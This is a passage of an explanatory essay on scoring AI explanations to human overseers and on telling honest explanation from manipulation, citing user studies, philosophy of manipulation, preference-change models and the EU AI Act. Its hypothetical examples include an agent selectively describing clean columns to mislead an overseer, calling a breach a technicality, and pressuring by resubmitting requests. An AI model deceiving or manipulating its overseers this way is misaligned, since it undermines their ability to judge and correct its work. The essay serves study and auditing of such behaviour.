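| The AI's full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who read the full trace, the text the model generates before answering, made just as many correct judgments. With 25 people in each group, chance could also easily explain differences of five or six points in how many wrong answers the groups accepted.

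If the estimates are right, which explanation is better depends on the overseer's preferences. The trace led people to accept about 8 points more of both the right and the wrong answers than the two-sided explanation did. An overseer who minds accepting a wrong answer more than rejecting a right one should therefore prefer the two-sided explanation.

Satisfaction is an unreliable guide to either choice. Participants rated traces and summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although the trace tied for the best accuracy. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people usually found written stories about a prediction more convincing than the raw feature scores. The stories also helped them understand the model, but did not affect whether they agreed with it. In an exploratory analysis of their own data, Marusich and colleagues found signs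 that more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### Scoring explanations by the decisions they lead to

Guo and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They start with a *decision task*, which consists of the same actions, states, probabilities and utilities as the approval rule. They then estimate how often each combination of case features, AI prediction and explanation occurs with each state.

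The *rational benchmark* is the average utility that an ideal reasoner would get by learning the features of each case, updating by Bayes' rule and choosing the best action. The *rational baseline* is what the same reasoner would get by choosing one action for every case without looking at any of them. Guo and colleagues use these to define three values:

- The *theoretic value* is the benchmark minus the baseline. It is the most that anyone could gain from telling cases apart, so it depends on the task and not on any particular explanation.
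- The *human-complementary value* is the benchmark minus what an ideal reasoner could achieve by knowing only people's unaided decisions. It measures how much useful information people are leaving unused.
- The *behavioural value* is the average utility that real people get with the explanation, minus what they get without it. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning explanations.

Suppose that 20% of an agent's files break the user's restriction, that a breach is nine times as bad as a completed errand is good, and that opening a file always shows whether it breaks the restriction. The approval rates for people are invented.

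| | Clean files approved | Harmful files approved | Average utility per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (reject everything) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| People without an explanation | 70% | 5% | 0.47 |
| People with a persuasive note | 90% | 15% | 0.45 |
| Benchmark | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The theoretic value is 0.80. An ideal reasoner who knew only people's unaided verdicts could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 0.80 − 0.47 = 0.33. The note's behavioural value is −0.02 because, although it raises the share of correct verdicts from 75% to 89%, the harm from the additional breaches slightly outweighs the benefit of the additional completed errands.

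Guo and colleagues also calculate what an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone. If the agent gives an assurance with 90% of clean files and 30% of harmful ones, approving only the files with an assurance yields 0.18, and opening the files adds the other 0.62. Still, an explanation with little information about the case can be useful if it leads people to look in the right place or to realize that the AI is often wrong.

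### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation, because an ideal reasoner who already has the features of the case and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two. Guo and colleagues call this result Proposition 1.

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If a person can work out one signal from another, the first can't be worth more than the second in any decision. Someone with *x* and *y* can compute *z*, so all three together can't be worth more than *x* and *y*. They can't be worth less either, because the person can ignore *z*, so the two sets of signals are worth the same. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the information the AI used to make it.

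This doesn't contradict the model by Li and colleagues, in which an explanation could help even a rational doctor. That doctor didn't know which signs the AI had seen, so the explanation provided new evidence. Proposition 1 also doesn't apply to an assistant that searches the web and quotes pages the overseer has never read.

Real overseers may have all the information and still fail to use it. Guo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen:

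- Some people take in only a blurred version of the features. An overseer may skim a spreadsheet of 4,000 rows and miss the column of invoice numbers. An explanation that points to the column makes the information cheaper to use.
- Some know the probabilities but don't reliably choose the best action. An explanation can help them judge whether the AI's prediction is correct, and therefore when to follow it.
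- Some know nothing about how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the truth. They have no basis for assessing an explanation, so it helps them only if it directly provides information about the state, such as the probability that the AI is right.

### What the framework finds in practice

Guo and colleagues apply their method to a biopsy decision, using hospital data. Doing a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and not doing one is worth 0.5, a figure they chose for demonstration. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so explanations have some room to help.

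One study compared two methods that score features with two that show similar past patients. The examples of past patients were more informative on their own, but all four explanations contained much less information than the full patient data. None added much to what the decisions already revealed. Those decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, not from physicians facing this choice, so the example doesn't show how explanations would affect real doctors.

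The researchers also reanalysed experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words, which by design did not reflect the AI's reasoning, raised it by 7. Any highlighting may have made people rely more on the AI, which was better at the task than they were. In another experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this, because the explanations added almost nothing to people's unaided decisions.

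Their last application is to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor had to tell from a model's output which kind it had been trained on. The explanations described between one and five patterns in the model's internal activity. Another AI, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor.

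Adding patterns made the explanations more informative up to three patterns, with little gain after that. The simulated auditor's accuracy did not improve with one or two patterns, but it rose by 2 points with three and by 4 points with five. Since the last two patterns added little information, the auditor had apparently not made full use of the first three.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, with less encouraging findings. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison.

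A reanalysis suggests that explanations may help when people can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) separated studies by whether participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

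Only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied feedback at random. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision and still found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Overseers often get less feedback than these participants did.

Explanations may also work better if designers build them around the decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that performance improved over an existing method when explanations were based on what the features reveal about the true state, not just about the AI's prediction.

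### Scoring a change in belief

When an explanation changes only beliefs, an evaluator can score the new beliefs against the truth. Suppose an agent calls 100 files safe, but 20 are harmful. Overseers initially estimate a 20% chance that each file is harmful. A persuasive note lowers their estimate to 8% for every file. An informative note leads them to report 4% for 75 files, of which 3 are harmful, and 68% for the other 25, of which 17 are harmful.

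| | Average reported risk, clean files | Average reported risk, harmful files | Average squared error | Utility per file (*b* = 1, *L* = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0 |
| Persuasive note | 8% | 8% | 0.174 | −1.00 |
| Informative note | 10% | 58% | 0.083 | 0.45 |

If the evaluator looked only at the clean files, where the AI was right, the persuasive note would seem slightly better. Its harm appears in the cases where the AI was wrong. The evaluator needs both kinds of case, because a note that made overseers suspicious of everything would do well if tested only on those where the AI was wrong.

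Beliefs are *calibrated* if, among all the files that overseers give a 20% risk, 20% turn out to be harmful. The persuasive note makes beliefs miscalibrated, because 20% of the files that overseers give an 8% risk after reading it are harmful. Overseers who give every file a 20% risk are calibrated, but their beliefs don't help anyone choose between files. The squared error is lowest when beliefs are calibrated and also differ between clean and harmful files.

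### Whose preferences should count

The framework assumes that the explanation leaves the overseer's utility function unchanged. Explanation B violates this assumption. Approving the file is worth −1.0 under the overseer's preferences before the explanation and +0.2 under their preferences after it, while rejecting the file is worth zero under both.

If an explanation changes an overseer's preferences but not their beliefs, neither the earlier nor the later preferences provide an independent test of the explanation. Each verdict is the best one by the preferences the overseer held when giving it, so the new verdict can't score higher than the original by the earlier preferences, or lower by the later ones. The evaluator's choice of preferences therefore decides the result, whatever the explanation contained.

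The case for using the earlier preferences is strongest when the AI, or its developer, benefits from approval. An explanation that made the overseer indifferent to breaches would lead them to approve everything. Judged by their later preferences, approving everything would be worth 0.80 per file, as much as finding every harmful file. A developer who scored explanations by those later preferences would have no reason to prefer informing overseers to making them stop caring.

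However, the overseer's earlier preferences may be mistaken. Suppose a company's policy treats a breach as nine times as bad as a completed errand is good, but the overseer misread it as three times. At a 20% risk of a breach, they would approve. After reading an explanation that quotes the policy correctly, they raise *L* to 9 and reject. Rejecting forgoes an expected gain of 0.2 under their earlier weight, but avoids an expected loss of 1.0 under the policy's weight.

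Someone who favours earlier preferences can answer this objection. If the overseer wanted to follow the policy all along, the explanation changed only their belief about the policy. The evaluator should then use the policy's factor of nine both before and after the explanation. They can check the quotation by reading the policy.

The question is harder to answer when there is no policy to consult. Suppose an overseer considers a breach nine times as bad as a completed errand is good when the supplier is large, but only three times as bad when the supplier is small. After reading an explanation that mentions the difference, the overseer can't think of a reason for it and starts using nine for both. Many people would call this an improvement, but scoring by the earlier preferences would count it as a loss whenever it changed a verdict. If the explanation had instead emphasised the harm done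 by delays, the same overseer might have settled on three for both. An AI's choice of which considerations to mention can therefore influence the preferences an overseer reaches on reflection.

The evaluator could therefore show overseers the strongest considerations on each side, ask for their preferences again, and give more weight to a new preference if they still hold it. This doesn't settle every case, since people may still disagree about which considerations are relevant. It also doesn't recover an earlier preference for someone who had never thought about the question.

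The evaluator can still separate an explanation's information from its effect on preferences. When the utilities are uncertain, Guo and colleagues propose calculating how much an ideal reasoner would gain from a signal at every possible decision threshold. If the reasoner would gain at least as much from one explanation as from another at every threshold, the first is more informative whatever the overseer's preferences.

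The agent gives its assurance with 90% of clean files and 30% of harmful ones. With *L* at 9, the assurance is worth 0.18. With *L* at 3, the baseline is to approve everything, which yields 0.20, while using the assurance yields 0.54, so the assurance is worth 0.34. It is therefore useful under either set of preferences. Explanation B contains no information about the file, so it is worth zero at every threshold. The difference between −1.0 and +0.2 comes entirely from how much the overseer minds a breach.

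## When influence through explanation counts as manipulation

Explanation B gave the overseer no information about report.csv and worked only by changing their preferences, making a breach seem less serious. Many people would call that manipulation. But an auditor can't identify manipulation just by measuring how an explanation changed the overseer's beliefs and preferences, because some manipulative explanations change only beliefs and some honest ones change preferences.

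### Misleading with the truth, persuading with an argument

Suppose report.csv has ten columns, and a file that breaches the restriction has raw data in exactly one of them. The agent's note describes six columns, all of which contain only monthly totals.

An overseer who assumes the agent picked the six columns at random has good reason to be reassured. A clean file would always produce such a note, while a file with one bad column would produce it only 40% of the time, because the bad column would usually be among the six. The odds of a breach therefore fall from 1/4 to 1/10, just below the 1/9 at which this overseer starts to approve.

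In fact, the agent chose six columns that looked clean. It could write the same kind of note about any file, so the note should have left the overseer's estimate of the risk at 20%. Every statement in the note is true, and the overseer reasoned correctly from what they knew. The note changed only the overseer's beliefs, not their preferences, but few people would say that the agent had informed the overseer.

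Suppose an overseer considers a breach only three times as bad as a completed errand is good. The agent describes the breach accurately and asks them to imagine being a supplier whose customer passed on their prices without permission. The overseer thinks about it overnight, finds no good reason to treat suppliers differently from themselves, and raises *L* from 3 to 9. They now reject the file at a 20% risk. The agent has appealed to the Golden Rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative, even when they rely more on feelings than on facts.

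The simple rule would no longer separate this argument from explanation B if its defenders said that the overseer discovered a moral fact, and that the argument therefore changed a belief. Explanation B would then also be a claim about a moral fact.

### Deception, secrecy and pressure

Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what defines it. One group of theories treats it as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. This definition covers both the note about six columns and a note that opens with the auditor's deadline and leaves the user's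 restriction to the last line.

The theory is less helpful with explanation B, because people disagree about how much concern for suppliers is appropriate, and therefore about whether the explanation made the overseer's concern fall short of an ideal. Philosophers also disagree about whether to use the influencer's own standards or objective ones. Under an objective standard, an agent that misreads a file and sincerely reports that it is clean could count as manipulative, unless the definition also required an intention to mislead.

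Other theories define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypass" means leaving a person's reasoning out entirely, hardly anything qualifies except subliminal messages, if they worked the way people imagine. But if "bypass" covers any influence that isn't rational, a graphic picture of the dangers of smoking is manipulative. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offered a more precise version, defining manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The note about six columns fits this definition well, because the overseer can see which columns the agent described but not how it chose them. If the agent had added that it left out any column containing raw data, the note would have lost its effect.

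But some manipulation, such as nagging or guilt-tripping, is obvious to the person being manipulated. An overseer knows they are being nagged when an agent resubmits a rejected request until they give in. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this kind of pressure in 1986 with the case of a patient who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. Other philosophers count an influence as manipulative if it involves either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

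| What the agent does | False belief about the file | Hidden method | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes only six clean columns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resubmits the request until the overseer gives in | No | No | Yes |
| Calls the breach a technicality (explanation B) | No | No | No |
| Asks the overseer to imagine being a supplier | No | No | No |

Explanation B and the argument about suppliers get the same answers in this table, although many people would object only to explanation B. The difference may be that the argument gives the overseer a reason they can examine, while "technicality" is only a label. Moti Gorin's 2018 definition focuses on this difference by treating manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the person's reasoning still works normally.

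For beliefs, the likelihood ratio roughly measures whether an explanation tracks reasons. An agent that writes equally reassuring notes about clean and harmful files has a ratio of 1. Preferences have no such ratio, but an investigator can check whether the AI would argue just as readily that breaches matter more if that would get its requests approved.

Gorin's test also has to specify which reasons count. An overseer who wants to go home has a reason to approve quickly, and a note that appeals to this wish tracks that reason even if it contains nothing about the suppliers.

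### Intent and harm

Some definitions of manipulation depend on the influencer's state of mind. Radim Belohrad, for example, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. To apply this to an AI, an auditor would have to establish what the AI intends, which may be harder than measuring how its explanations affect overseers.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation is broader. In his view, people manipulate when they use a method of influence without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A developer could do this by training an agent to write notes that overseers approve, and never checking whether the notes work equally well for harmful files. This would count as manipulation even if nobody at the company wanted overseers to make mistakes.

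Harm alone is a poor test of manipulation. Suppose an agent frightens an overseer into rejecting a file that does contain raw rows. The overseer is better off, but could still object to the agent's methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. In oversight, the harm also often falls on someone other than the target. A misleading note about report.csv may expose the suppliers' prices without harming the overseer.

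### Explaining and manipulating by the same means

Even a completely honest AI would have to simplify to help an overseer understand a file of 4,000 rows. It would omit most of the details, including some that are arguably relevant, and emphasise whatever made the important points clear. A skilled manipulator also omits and emphasises details. The difference seems to be whether the overseer ends up with a better understanding. Truthfulness isn't enough to distinguish the two, because the choice and order of true statements can mislead.

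Understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for producing it gives the AI an incentive to bring about a particular state of mind in the overseer, which is part of why manipulation is worrying. Some safeguards can still help. Developers can forbid the most extreme practices, and an AI whose goals are close to the overseer's has less to gain from manipulation.

Every explanation has to emphasise something, but that doesn't make a deliberate choice of emphasis harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses an analogy to answer a similar defence of nudges. Passengers on a crowded subway can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an agent has to begin its note somewhere, but that doesn't justify choosing the opening most likely to make the overseer forget the restriction.

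### Definitions for AI designers

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviewed attempts to define manipulation precisely enough to build an AI that avoids it. He concluded that none of the definitions works for the systems whose safety he studies, which are possible future AIs that learn in a way loosely like the human brain.

Byrnes suspects that the everyday concept of manipulation is confused. If Bob gets someone to press a button by lying about what it does, people attribute the action to Bob's will rather than to that person's. According to Byrnes, this treats a person's will as if it had no causes, but people's deepest wishes are also caused by things such as their biology and surroundings. An AI that could predict people well would find no point where outside influence stopped and the person's own will began.

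In 2024 Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for changing people's values, for better or worse, compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only what people want for its own sake. The AI could tell someone that a shop was closed, since that would change only their plan to go there, but it shouldn't make them care more about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Byrnes acknowledged that he may have overstated the objection, but he still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI such an abstract motive.

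That difficulty matters less for auditors, who only need to recognise the change. They can approximate Harms's comparison by using a control group that sees no explanation. But his stopgap would also rule out the argument about suppliers, and Harms regrets that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy.

Another proposal is for the AI to provide relevant information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches people's intuitions well, but he doubts that an AI could teach anyone something new and unintuitive without caring whether they understood it. It would have to notice their confusions and plan how to correct them. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, it would also be steering what they wanted.

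One reply to Byrnes is that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument perfectly but rejected it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to persuade them further. In the invoice case, a developer could reward the agent when overseers correctly answer questions about all ten columns, and give it the same reward whether they approve or reject. The note about six columns would then earn a lower reward than a full description. Another reply is that an AI should influence people only in limited and open ways. For example, if it thought the company's guidelines were mistaken, it should leave a note explaining why, rather than frame its ordinary answers to get the guidelines changed.

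Byrnes argues that limiting an AI's overall impact wouldn't separate manipulation from good advice, since changing someone's goals usually has large effects but good advice does too. Jacob Cannell has proposed that AIs should try to increase people's power to shape their own future, but he acknowledged in his reply that such an AI might find manipulation the best way to do so. He compared the problem to raising children, and thinks any approach to alignment will face it.

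The remaining idea is to judge influence by what the person would endorse on reflection. The AI would be advising people if it moved them towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulating them if it moved them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth exploring but wonders whether such reflection has a definite result and whether anyone would like that result. Asking people afterwards can't replace this test because, as he notes, a successfully brainwashed person is glad to have been brainwashed. People can avoid this problem by judging an influence in advance. For example, most people who have never taken heroin don't want to start, even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more.

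Several replies argue that clear cases of manipulation are enough in practice. A user could tell an AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative, and to report anything borderline. The risk is that the AI gradually changes what the user considers manipulative. Advance consent can also fail, since some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

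### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models the problem formally. In the usual model of sequential decisions, an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, with a single reward function scoring every action. The paper adds a *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how a person evaluates the AI's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

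In their main example, the AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he scores each exposure at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Suppose the AI exposes him in ten rounds in a row:

| Whose scores count | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −1,000 |
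| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each round | +800 |

The best policy under Bob's natural reward function is never to expose him, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the best policy under the other is always to expose him, even if he has stopped being one. No policy is best under both, so someone has to decide which reward function should count.

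If the AI maximises the scores Bob gives at the time, it accepts −100 in the first round to get +100 in every later one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-term clicks have roughly this incentive. Using Bob's initial reward function avoids the problem if he starts in his natural state, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

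The paper compared eight possible objectives and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the AI could do nothing. One of the cautious objectives allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person might come to have. It would block explanation B, but it could also block the argument about suppliers, because that argument leads the overseer to reject a file whose approval was worth 0.2 by their original preferences.

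The model can't show whether an influence is legitimate. Suppose the AI persuades Bob to go to exercise classes, which he hates until he is fit and then loves. The numbers could be the same, but many people would approve of this influence. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can fit a different story.

Part of the difficulty is that a cognitive state combines preferences with beliefs and emotions, so the model would treat explanations A and B as the same kind of change. Bob the conspiracy theorist may want conspiracy material because he thinks it is true. If it is false, his two reward functions don't deserve equal authority, because one rests on a mistake. An investigator could ask what he would want to see if he learned that the theories were false. If he would lose interest, correcting the belief resolves the conflict. If he would still want the material because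 he enjoys it, his preferences have changed too, and it remains unclear which of his two reward functions should count.

### Capping the change in preferences

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) model beliefs and preferences separately. They accept that any AI people use regularly will influence their preferences, and propose limiting how much. They measure this influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences with the AI and their expected preferences under a baseline policy. They cap both the distance at each step and the sum of the distances over time.

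Suppose we measure the overseer's preference by the natural logarithm of *L*. If *L* would stay at 9 under the baseline and the cap on the distance is 0.3, explanations could lower *L* to about 6.7 but no further. Explanation B lowers it to 3, a distance of 1.10, which exceeds the cap.

Kanwal and Tran's formula caps the total distance from the baseline at each step, although they describe this cap as a limit on the speed of change. Capping the distance is stricter, because an AI couldn't get around it by making many small shifts in the same direction. The cap on the sum of these distances is stricter still over long periods. If the overseer's preferences stay 0.3 away from the baseline, each step adds 0.3 to the sum, which exceeds a cap of 1 at the fourth step even if the preferences changed for a good reason.

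The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without the AI is a bad standard when their existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The formula also compares average preferences, so it might not detect an explanation that raised *L* in some cases and lowered it equally in others.

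Two of their other constraints cover problems that a cap would miss. One requires that people don't regret how things went, judging by their final preferences. This has the weakness Byrnes describes, because an AI could shape those preferences. The other requires that the factual beliefs behind people's preferences don't become less accurate on average. The note about six columns would fail this test, because it moves the overseer's estimate away from the true risk.

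### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these tests. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can fall on other people, so the suppliers' losses could count even if the overseer lost nothing. Many misleading notes would still fall outside the ban because the harm they cause isn't significant.

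Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since warnings didn't prevent over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

Neither article distinguishes between changing someone's beliefs and changing their preferences. An explanation that gave an overseer accurate facts but made them care less about suppliers would be hard to assess under Article 5, because that article refers to an informed decision.

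### What an auditor can report

The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that applied ethics often doesn't need an agreed definition of manipulation. It is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the accusation and ask whether that feature is a problem. An auditor can do this by asking what changed, whether the influence tracked reasons, whether the AI disclosed how it worked, and who gained.

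The belief and preference measurements show what changed. The auditor can test whether an explanation tracked reasons by giving the agent matched pairs of files, identical except that one contains raw data, and comparing the notes it writes on each. They can test the effect of disclosure by telling a random half of the overseers how the agent chose what to include. To find out who gained, the auditor has to look beyond the overseers at what the agent's training rewarded, how its developer makes money, and who is harmed by a breach.

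These are invented results for the two notes that broke the simple rule:

| | Note about six columns | Argument about suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Estimated risk fell from 20% to 9% | *L* rose from 3 to 9 |
| Tracking reasons | The agent wrote equally reassuring notes about clean and harmful files | The agent made the argument only when a file contained suppliers' data |
| Disclosure | The agent hid its selection, and overseers who learned of it returned to 20% | The agent stated the whole argument, and learning why it did so changed nothing |
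| Who gained | The developer, which earns a fee for each completed errand | The suppliers |

An organisation could use these results to justify banning notes like the one about six columns, even if not everyone agreed that such notes were manipulative. For instance, it could prohibit any explanation that stops influencing overseers once they know how the agent composed it.

The answers won't always agree. Suppose the agent's developer also sells a secure file-transfer service, and the agent mentions the suppliers' interests only when a rejection might lead to a sale. The overseer may still have good reason to accept the argument, since the developer's profit doesn't reduce the suppliers' losses. The auditor should report both that the overseer could examine the argument and found it convincing, and that the agent doesn't mention the suppliers' interests when the developer has nothing to sell.
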